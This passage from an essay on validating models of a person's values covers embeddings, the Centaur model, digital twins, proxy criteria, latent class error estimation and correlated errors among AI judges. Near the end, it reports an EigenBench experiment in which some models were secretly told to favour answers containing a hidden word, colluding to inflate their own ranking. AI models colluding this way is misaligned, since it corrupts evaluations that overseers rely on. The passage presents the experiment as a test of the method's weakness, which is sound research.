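A language model can reproduce much of Schwartz's structure without anyone filling in a questionnaire. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026) converted the questionnaire's items into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then processed the embeddings so that opposed values could have negative correlations. The resulting similarities between values explained 55% of the variance in the similarities found in human data, and the map of values resembled one built from answers in 49 countries.

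An optimistic reading is that people have written so much about what they want that a model trained on their writing can learn which values go together. If so, researchers could use embeddings to test draft questions inexpensively. But the result also raises a doubt about the human data, since people may give similar answers to "being successful is important to her" and "she likes to impress others" partly because the sentences mean similar things. Some of the circle could then reflect similarities in the meanings of value words rather than what motivates people.

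The human answers and the embeddings depend on the same wording, and the model's training text may include discussions of Schwartz's theory. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the agreement between them is therefore closer to a correlation within one method than to a correlation between different methods. A stricter test would be whether Schwartz's circle of values also appears in what people do, for instance whether those who give up more money for prestige also give up less for their friends. The embeddings also show only that achievement and power are similar, not whether a particular person cares about either.

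### Whether a network of correlations is enough

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected to the whole approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, regardless of how the scores correlate with other measures.

Suppose a measure meant to capture how much people value status actually detects how senior their jobs are. Senior people probably work later, care more about titles and describe themselves as more ambitious, so the score could satisfy every prediction in the network. Yet someone who inherited the family firm and doesn't care about prestige would also score high. On Borsboom's account the score is invalid, because how much she values status didn't produce it.

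A defender of Cronbach and Meehl can reply that nobody sees causes directly, so we still need a network to find out whether Borsboom's conditions hold. Borsboom and his colleagues themselves distinguish validity, which is a fact about the test, from validation, which is finding out whether the test is valid. If seniority is the rival explanation, the developer can add people who have seniority without ambition, or the reverse, such as heirs and ambitious trainees. The reply seems right, but it implies that a network is weak evidence unless it distinguishes the proposed cause from its rivals. Experiments that change the supposed cause are stronger evidence, as when Ballesta and colleagues stimulated monkeys' brains and altered their choices between juices.

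The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. A general factor summarises how people differ, and it need not correspond to any quantity within any one person. Borsboom later helped develop models in which the symptoms of depression cause one another, so that poor sleep leads to tiredness and tiredness to low mood, without a single hidden quantity causing them all. Valuing status might work the same way. Ana's late evenings at the office could bring praise, the praise could make her think of herself as ambitious, and that self-image could keep her working late. Her measures would then correlate even though no underlying "regard for status" was causing them.

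How much this matters depends on what the report on Ana is about. If it is about what drives her choices, Borsboom's test is the right one, because the report claims to have found a cause. If it is about what she would endorse after informed reflection, that reflection hasn't happened yet, so it can't have caused anything in today's scan. At most, the scan could detect present dispositions that would also shape her later conclusions. To call that a measure of her reflective values, a developer would have to show that those dispositions lead to the conclusions the developer claims they do.

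## Stand-ins for the missing ground truth

A developer who trusts her measurements still has to decide what to compare the finished value model with. She can't compare it directly with what Ana values, so she needs a proxy criterion. Six such criteria are available in practice, and they don't all approximate the same meaning of "what Ana values".

| Proxy criterion | How the developer gets it | Which meaning it approximates | Which way it errs |
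|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | Hide part of Ana's log, fit the model to the rest, and predict the hidden part | What drives her choices | Counts habits, mistakes and a lack of options as values |
| Self-reports | Ask her, in an interview or a questionnaire | What she says she values | Towards the person she would like to be |
| Repeated answers | Ask the same questions again some weeks later | What she says she values | Makes stable errors look like knowledge |
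| Later satisfaction or regret | Ask her about a decision months afterwards | What she would endorse after reflection | Towards how things happened to turn out |
| Better-informed choices | Give her relevant facts and let her choose again | What she would endorse after reflection | Towards the opinions of whoever picked the facts |
| Other people's behaviour | See what similar people choose | What drives choices, on average | Towards the typical person |

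### Held-out choices

The developer could fit Ana's reward function to ten months of her log and use it to predict the other two. This takes little extra work because the log already exists.

The score needs a baseline, though. If Ana stays late on 73% of evenings, a program that always answers "late" will be right about 73% of the time. The choice of which evenings to hide also matters. If they are scattered through the year, the model can do well by copying the evenings on either side. The developer would learn more by hiding all of August, when the office is quiet and nobody notices who stays.

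Even a hard test of this kind scores a model on how well it predicts what Ana did, whether or not she wanted to do it, so the reversed value model would do exactly as well as the original.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used held-out choices on a much larger scale. To build their model, Centaur, they further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict what people did in 160 psychology experiments transcribed into plain text. The data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

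Centaur is a Llama model given extra training on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The score was the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks 0.56. These averages mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur scored best in all but one experiment. It also beat the psychologists' models when a familiar game's story used magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a gambling game had a third option added.

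This is good evidence about how people in general behave in such experiments, but weaker evidence about any one of them. Centaur's input for each prediction includes what the same person did earlier in the session. But the training data mostly leave out people's age, personality and circumstances, which Binz and colleagues name as a gap.

### Predicting choices without representing values

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's input on the four tasks where it does best. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to answer J every time. A model that followed that order should have answered J, and so failed to match people's actual choices. Centaur still predicted those choices better than the psychologists' models did, on all four tasks and in both versions. When Liu and Ding removed everything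 except the sequence of past button presses, Centaur still outperformed those models on two of the four tasks.

They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as whether people tend to repeat their last answer or switch. A program could similarly predict many of Ana's evenings without containing anything about status or children, because her late evenings come in runs. Suppose her firm stopped announcing who had stayed late, and Ana began to go home at five. The program would keep predicting late evenings until it had seen enough early ones, but a model in which she values recognition could predict the change in advance.

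Liu and Ding's evidence has limits. Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions than without them, so it makes some use of the context. Even with the instructions deleted, the text still included sentences telling people how many points they had just won, and a reader could guess much of the task from those. It seems about right to say, as an outside commentator does in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that a critique covering four tasks shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider programme.

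Other critics object that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that if we judge only by outputs, we may rate a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur could model data from any domain of behaviour, human or not. Binz and colleagues did check that the trained model is specific to people. In one study it predicted human responses 64% of the time and an artificial agent's only 35% of the time. But a model can be specific to people without working the way they do. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from a human's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even if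 Centaur behaved like a person in such tests, it would be unclear what we had learned about the mind.

Good prediction can still help people find explanations. In one of the experiments, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy, and turned its description into a formula. The formula fitted the choices much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't, and found that participants had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula, still readable by a person, weighed both the experts' reliability and the majority view, and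 scored 71.7, which matches Centaur.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of participants in fifty experiments, tests the resulting theories on ten experiments with people, and argues that such theories can generalise to humans.

A developer could use a black-box predictor of Ana's evenings the way Binz and colleagues used Centaur, to find the evenings that the model of her values should have been able to predict but didn't. The developer would then use the predictor to improve the value model, and would not count the predictor's own score as evidence about what Ana values.

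### Self-reports and the noise ceiling

If the report is about what Ana says she values, her answers are the ground truth. For the other two meanings, her answers are a proxy, probably biased towards the mother and engineer she would like to be. In either case, the developer has to allow for people sometimes giving different answers to the same question.

Suppose Ana answers 100 yes-or-no questions about her attitudes and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. A model matches 68 of her first answers. It seems unfair to mark the model out of 100 when Ana herself managed only 80, so researchers divide one figure by the other:

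$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{0.68}{0.80} = 0.85$$

The 80% stands in for the noise ceiling, which is the best score a model could reach given Ana's inconsistency. How close it is to the ceiling depends on how she is inconsistent. She might have firm answers to 60 of the questions and answer the other 40 at random. She would then repeat about 60 + 20 = 80 answers, and the best possible model would also match about 80. Or she might lean one way on every question and give her usual answer 89% of the time. Her two answers would still agree about 80% of the time ($0.89^2 + 0.11^2$), but a model that always gave her usual answer would match 89%, because Ana's second set of answers contains random slips of its own, which a model need not copy. The model that matched 68 would then have reached only 76% of the real ceiling.

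The score also depends on things that have little to do with how accurately the model represents Ana's values. If she remembers her first answers, she will repeat more of them, which raises the 80 and makes the model look worse. If she changes her mind during the two weeks, the 80 falls and the model looks better.

Errors that Ana makes on both occasions are a more serious problem. Suppose that 10 of her 80 repeated answers describe the mother she thinks she ought to be, and that the model that scored 68 matched all ten. A second model gives the true answers on those ten and the same answers as the first model on the rest. It matches only 58 of Ana's answers, so its normalised accuracy is about 0.73. The second model describes Ana more accurately but scores lower, and asking her a third time wouldn't reveal this, because she would give the same ten answers again.

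### Digital twins

In this literature, a digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study to score such imitations against how consistently people answer the same questions themselves. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the person, and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

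The first version of the study reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which matches 69.4% of participants' answers with the interviews alone and 72.8% when it also has their answers to other survey questions. Participants matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later, so the normalised scores are 0.87 and 0.92.

Those figures sound close to perfect, but someone who gave the sample's most common answer to every question would match 59.3%, for a normalised accuracy of 0.75, without knowing anything about the person. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between that baseline and the retest the twin covers:

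$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 0.67$$

Two thirds is still a good result. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews, and they estimate that the transcripts directly answer only about one in ten of the remaining questions. For about another four in ten, the transcripts give some basis for inferring the answer. For instance, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

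The more important result for a value model comes from five games with real money, where people decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with both interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 in predicting people's choices. The error was 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. So a long account of someone's life helped predict their survey answers but not what they would do with their money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour, which is the gap between Ana's denial and her year of late evenings.

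Another project, Twin-2K-500, built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions, and reported an accuracy of 72% and a normalised accuracy of 0.88. Its test questions came from well-known experiments and surveys, which may have been in the language model's training text. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. They measured a twin's accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between its answers and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83.

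| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on the new questions was 74.8%, slightly higher than the 72% in the earlier test. But the new test included baselines that the earlier one lacked, and they show that the personal answers added almost nothing to accuracy. A model given no information about the individuals did nearly as well, and the difference in accuracy between using 500 answers and using 14 demographic facts could easily be chance.

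Personal data did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order on each question. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, and demographic twins answer 3 for both. Twins given personal data might answer 3 and 5, which is still wrong by one point each but puts the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is low. If people's answers had a reliability of only 0.5, the highest possible correlation would still be about 0.71.

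The twins were also closer to the model given no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175) than to the people they were imitating (0.252). They did worse than usual on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and seemed to lean towards that answer. The question of whether a mother puts status above her children also has a more socially acceptable answer.

Park and colleagues ran the same comparison on their own twins and got a better result. Twins built from interviews and survey answers matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64%. A better language model may explain some of the difference, though Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and got modest results at best. The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. Park and colleagues mostly used survey answers to predict other survey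 answers, and when they tested the twins on games with money, the personal data stopped helping too.

Later tests measure individual prediction more directly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that a model can predict personality scores with low average error without capturing the individual, because many models stay close to what people in general would answer. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

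*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) checks for this by measuring how a twin's error (its answer minus the person's) changes as the person's answer rises. A twin that gives everyone the average answer of 4 is 3 points too high for someone who answers 1 and 3 points too low for someone who answers 7, so its error falls by one point for each point the person's answer rises, a slope of −1. A perfect twin's error stays at zero. Ana's developer could run this check on a group of people who had gone through the same pipeline. If the slope were near −1, she would know that the report on Ana mostly described the group.

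### Regret and better information

If Ana takes the promotion, the developer can ask her a year later whether she is glad she did. Her answer will draw on experience she lacked when she chose, which makes it a better guide than her log to what she would endorse after reflection. But it also depends on luck. If the firm loses its largest client in her first month, she may regret a choice that suited her values.

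She may also get used to the job or, because she can't undo the choice, persuade herself that she chose well. Either would make her more satisfied with whatever she chose, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that a value model was right. Regret is somewhat stronger evidence that it was wrong, at least when nothing unlucky has happened. Either way, she doesn't find out how she would have felt about the alternative.

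The developer could avoid the wait by giving Ana better information before she decides. She might tell Ana that the new job takes ten more hours a week, introduce her to two people who do it, and ask her to choose again. If Ana then turns it down, her earlier enthusiasm probably rested on a false belief about the job.

This comes closest to observing what Ana would endorse after informed reflection, but whoever picks the facts influences the result. Ana will probably choose differently after hearing from two people who love the job than after hearing from two who are about to quit. The developer could measure this influence by giving different selections of facts to similar people. She can't measure it properly with Ana alone, because Ana would already know the first selection when she heard the second. The facts also have to be about the job. If the developer tells Ana what the system concluded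 about her and Ana then agrees, her agreement is a different and more suspect kind of evidence.

### What scans of forty people reveal about thousands

The last proxy is what other people do. If most engineers with young children leave this sort of job within a year, that is some evidence that Ana would too, and it may be the best available when her own data are poor. But relying on it pulls the value model towards the typical person, just as the digital twins stayed close to their demographic group.

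Some of the most impressive results in decoding value from brains rely on stand-ins for ground truth. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) uses fMRI scans of 37 people deciding whether to fund crowdfunding projects and 40 people deciding whether to watch videos, along with choices about the same projects and videos later collected from 2,956 and 992 people online, respectively.

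Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, forecast which projects and videos the online groups would favour, but the scanned people's own choices did not do so reliably. For the crowdfunding projects, a model using two brain regions explained 25% of the variation in popularity, compared with 10% for a model using the scanned people's choices. For the videos, the figures were 22% and under 1%. The brain-based forecasts also worked for the quarter of the online group that least resembled the scanned people in demographic traits such as age and income. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* reports a similar result, in which group activity in the anterior insula forecast next-day changes in the direction of share prices, but the scanned people's choices did not.

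It would be easy to cite these studies as proof that a scanner can read what a person values. Genevsky and colleagues' own explanation shows why they aren't. They write the value of option $o$ to person $i$ as

$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}$$

where $V_{ao}$ is a part that people share and $V_{io}$ is a part peculiar to that person. Averaging over $n$ people gives

$$\bar{U}_o = V_{ao} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} V_{io}$$

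If the personal parts are independent, the spread of their average is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original spread, or about 16% for 40 people. The forecast therefore works largely because averaging removes most of what makes each person different. A report on Ana that described only what she shares with everyone else would be of little use to her.

Findings from the two brain regions fit this explanation. Responses to the same project or video were significantly correlated across people in the nucleus accumbens but not in the medial prefrontal cortex. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted people's own choices from one trial to the next but did not forecast what the online groups chose. A developer who selected brain regions by how well they forecast a market could therefore discard a region that reflects what is particular to Ana.

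### When the proxies disagree

Economists often use surveys of happiness or life satisfaction to estimate what people would choose if they were well informed. This assumes people choose what they think will make them happiest. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested that assumption on 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students. One question presented a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed about 6. Most versions of the survey asked people both which option they thought they would choose and which would give them a happier life.

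The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, and expected happiness predicted choice better than anything else the researchers measured. But agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on things like the scenario and the wording. Among the students, agreement was lowest in scenarios designed to resemble the important decisions in their lives.

Many of the mismatches followed a pattern. At a given level of expected happiness, people tended to choose the option they thought offered a stronger sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. They were also more likely to choose the option with more money than to expect it to make them happier. Random slips can't explain this pattern, and the main results held up when Benjamin and colleagues gave some people the same survey twice to allow for such slips. False beliefs about the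 jobs can't explain it either, because people based both answers on the same beliefs.

These choices were hypothetical, which might have made people seem more high-minded than they are. But in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin and colleagues found something similar with real decisions. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked hospital training posts for the national scheme that assigns graduates to them. The students' official rankings and their rankings by expected well-being implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige. Life satisfaction came closer to the official rankings than momentary happiness did. A value model fitted to the official rankings would therefore contain different trade-offs from one fitted to the well-being rankings, even though the same students gave both within the same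 few weeks.

This limits how well any value model can score on both proxies. When a person chooses between two options and the proxies disagree, a model can match either her choice or her expected happiness, but not both. If they disagree 17% of the time, a model that predicts one perfectly scores 83% on the other, and no model can average more than 91.5% across the two, even with a better decoder or a larger dataset.

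Benjamin and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which method best reveals what people prefer, and that real choices can be the worse guide when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts them. Ana's situation with her manager is a fairly good example.

Suppose Ana expects a promotion to make her less happy and takes it anyway. A developer who scores the value model against choices will count this as evidence that Ana values status, while one who scores it against expected happiness will count it as a mistake. Combining the two scores would make sense if both were noisy measures of one quantity, but here they differ partly because Ana cares about things other than her own happiness. So a developer who picks a proxy is also deciding what she means by "values".

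## Estimating error from several imperfect measures

Doctors often want to know how accurate a new test is when they have no perfect test to compare it with. If they treat an older, imperfect test as the truth, the new one usually looks worse than it is, because every disagreement counts against it. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the example of computer diagnoses scored against a physician's.

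A developer who scored a model of Ana's values against Ana's own answers could make the same mistake. If the model and Ana are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68%, so the model would score 68% even though its accuracy is 80%.

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that can estimate how often each of several measures is wrong without treating any of them as perfect. It uses the pattern of agreement among their results on the same questions. "Latent" means that the right answers are hidden.

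Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) develops a version for errors in patients' records. In its example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, according to Walter and Irwig's review, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988). The calculation has four steps.

1. Guess each patient's true state, for instance from the majority opinion.
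2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out each anaesthetist's error rates and how common each state is.
3. Use those error rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to anaesthetists who seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The developer could do the same with Ana by drawing up 1,000 comparisons between a work outcome and a family outcome, such as praise from the director or an hour at the school play. For each comparison, she would use the scan decoder, the choice model and a long questionnaire separately to estimate whether Ana values the work outcome more. The comparisons correspond to the patients, and the three measures correspond to the anaesthetists. In psychiatry, many mental health outcomes also lack a diagnostic standard, and *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* explores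 latent class models there.

### Counting the unknowns

A yes-or-no measure has two error rates: how often it gives "yes" when the truth is "no", and how often it gives "no" when the truth is "yes". The developer also doesn't know the prevalence, the share of comparisons whose right answer is "yes". With two measures, that makes five unknowns.

Two measures can give four combinations of answers, but the shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent frequencies. Many different sets of error rates would fit those frequencies equally well, no matter how many comparisons Ana completes.

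| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two measures, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three measures, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four measures, one population | 15 | 9 |

In general, $R$ measures used in $S$ populations give $(2^R - 1)S$ frequencies for estimating $2R + S$ unknowns. This count assumes that each measure has the same error rates in every population, so a second population adds only one unknown, its prevalence. The two prevalences have to differ, or the second population adds no useful information.

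Hui and Walter showed how to estimate error rates using two tests and two populations. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the first group and 72% in the second, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%.

They could partly check these results, because the sanatorium study also reported how the tests did on 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of those patients, which is good evidence that the method worked, at least for estimating missed cases. The developer has no comparable group of confirmed cases, because no test can confirm that Ana values praise over the school play.

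She could still split Ana's comparisons into two "populations", such as those with large rewards at work and those with small ones. The right answer would probably be "yes" more often in the first group. But the decoder might also be more accurate for large rewards, which would violate the assumption of equal error rates.

The equations also have a second solution that fits the data equally well. It swaps the ill and the healthy, which makes both tests wrong nearly all the time. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the standard test has some practical use. Ana's developer must make the same kind of assumption to exclude the reversed value model.

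### How shared errors look like accuracy

The most important assumption is that the errors are independent once we know the true answer. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that if we know whether an animal has the disease, learning the result of one test shouldn't change what we expect from the other.

The simplest case shows how much depends on it. Let two measures each be right with probability $p$, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

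$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$, and assuming that the measures do better than guessing, gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If the decoder and the questionnaire agree on 68% of comparisons, the square root is 0.6, so the developer can estimate their accuracy $p$ as 0.80 without knowing any of the right answers.

Now let the two measures make many of the same mistakes, while each remains right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the results might be these:

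| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 750 |
| Only the decoder right | 160 | 50 |
| Only the questionnaire right | 160 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 150 |
| Agreement | 68% | 90% |
| True accuracy of each | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The developer knows how often the two measures agree, but she can't tell which of those agreements are correct. So when agreement rises to 90%, the formula gives an accuracy of about 0.95, even though neither measure has improved.

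A third measure can make this worse. Say the choice model is also right 80% of the time, but its errors are independent of the other two. It agrees with each of them on 68% of comparisons. If errors really were independent, any two measures would satisfy

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Applying this to all three pairs gives the decoder and the questionnaire an estimated accuracy of 0.95 and the choice model 0.70. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the three-measure model even fits the data perfectly. The developer would conclude that the choice model is the least accurate, when its estimate is lower because the other two measures share mistakes that it doesn't make.

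This can happen with real data. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung's lining in the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. In the latent class estimates, two of them missed about a quarter of cases and the third missed 36%. But Walter and Irwig note that the results would also fit if the two who seemed better shared errors. The data couldn't be used to test this because all seven frequencies were needed to estimate the model's seven unknowns.

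Four measures give six more frequencies than the model needs to estimate its unknowns, enough to test whether the model fits. If only two of the four share errors, those two will agree more often than the model allows, and the test may detect this. But if all four share errors to the same degree, the model can fit perfectly and still overestimate every measure's accuracy. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) makes the general point that when AI systems grade other systems' answers and the right answers are unknown, their grades can be explained with or without shared errors.

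Statisticians can also build dependence into the model, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does for AI judges with shared prompts or weaknesses. But each link between measures adds an unknown to estimate. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* suggests that researchers should ideally decide in advance which tests are linked, based on how the tests work.

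### Why Ana's measures would share errors

A decoder inherits the errors in its training labels, so one trained on Ana's ratings probably shares errors with her questionnaire, and one trained on her choices probably shares errors with the choice model.

The same AI system might also label the photographs Ana sees in the scanner, sort her evenings into "work" and "family", and interpret her written answers. If it tends to treat any mention of a deadline as a sign of ambition, all three measures could overstate how much she values status.

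Using a different AI system for each measure may help less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine language models from seven model families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

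$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.39 between them, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Using Dawid and Skene's method, or giving better judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Some of those 51 items may not be plain mistakes. Kohli treated the majority answer among 100 people as correct, and notes that people disagree systematically on such items. If 55 people gave one answer and 45 gave another, nine models that sided with the 45 would all count as wrong.

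Stronger models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of leading models and smaller, openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07. A developer might therefore gain more independence by adding a weaker model than by adding another strong one, though the weaker model also makes more errors.

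She could also reduce shared errors by collecting the scans and the questionnaire on different days and having separate teams analyse them without seeing each other's results. Some shared errors will remain because certain comparisons are hard for every measure. If Ana values two outcomes almost equally, the scan, the log and the questionnaire may all rank them in the wrong order, just as several tests may miss a mild case of a disease.

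To find shared errors, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to count how often judges are wrong together. This is harder in Ana's case. The developer can trust the answer when comparing Ana's children's safety with praise from the director, but every reasonable measure will get that right, leaving no errors to compare. The developer needs difficult comparisons with known answers, which are rare.

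She could instead remove a suspected link between the measures, for example by retraining the decoder on Ana's purchases rather than her ratings. If its agreement with the questionnaire then fell from 90% to about 70%, while its predictions for ordinary goods stayed as good as before, much of the earlier agreement probably came from both measures relying on ratings.

### EigenBench

A method that relies almost entirely on agreement needs some evidence that agreement tracks the truth. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) looked for such evidence in the related problem of ranking language models by how well they follow a set of values, such as kindness, using only the models' judgments of one another.

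Two models answer the same question, usually one that people had asked on Reddit. A third reads both answers and a list of criteria for kindness, without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the kinder answer or declares a tie. It also sees the answers in the opposite order, and if it reverses its preference, the result counts as a tie. From thousands of these comparisons, the software estimates $T_{ij}$, the share of its trust that judge $i$ gives to model $j$. Each model's score is then

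$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}$$

The scores appear on both sides because a model with a higher score also has more influence as a judge. Suppose model A gives 0.6 of its trust to itself and 0.4 to model B, while B gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to itself. Then $t_A = 0.6\,t_A + 0.8\,t_B$, so A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. This weighting makes sense only if kinder models are also better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues think that is probably true of kindness but may not be true of other traits, such as speaking plainly.

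They first tested the method on questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, then judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the correct order, far better than chance. But 11 of the 12 mistakes were among the nine best models, where the method got almost a third of the pairs wrong. It was better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones, whose true scores were closer together.

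The test shows that the software works and that agreement among these models can be evidence of the truth. But on GPQA's science questions, competent models can agree because they reach the right answer, while their mistakes can scatter across three wrong options. Models may agree about kindness because their developers trained them on similar text and rewarded similar manners. GPQA doesn't measure how much of the agreement about kindness comes from that.

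Even when judges are tested against human labels, their accuracy in one area may not carry over to another. The three leading judges tested by Hossain and colleagues averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench but 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset focused on safety. The accuracy of their majority vote fell from 93% to 68%, although their errors were about equally correlated on both datasets.

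Chang and colleagues also compared the models' judgments of kindness with those of seven people, including some of the paper's authors. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their trust scores for each of eight models. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers concluded that models approximate people's judgments about as well as people approximate each other's.

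However, the formula for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Leaving out those zeros raises the average distance to about 0.37, so the models were closer to people than people were to one another. But a judge near the middle of a varied group will often be closer to its members than they are to each other. Each person also judged only about 50 scenarios, so chance alone would make people's scores differ. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model could stand in for any particular person, such as Ana.

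In another test, Chang and colleagues deliberately introduced a shared error by telling some models to include a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. These models' scores rose quickly as more of them joined, but the honest models' scores hardly changed relative to one another. The colluding models didn't always follow the instruction. Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful instruction, the colluding models would dominate the ranking once they formed a majority.

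### When several answers are reasonable

When Chang and colleagues had one model imitate 20 historical figures, the religious and secular figures interpreted the same criteria for kindness differently. A latent class model like the one Dawid and Skene used assumes that each question has one right answer, so it would treat some of those differences as mistakes.

Researchers face the same problem when they test AI judges against human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why raters' answers differ: raters may interpret the question differently, make careless errors, or find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. Only the careless errors are mistakes, but a record of single answers doesn't distinguish them from the other two.

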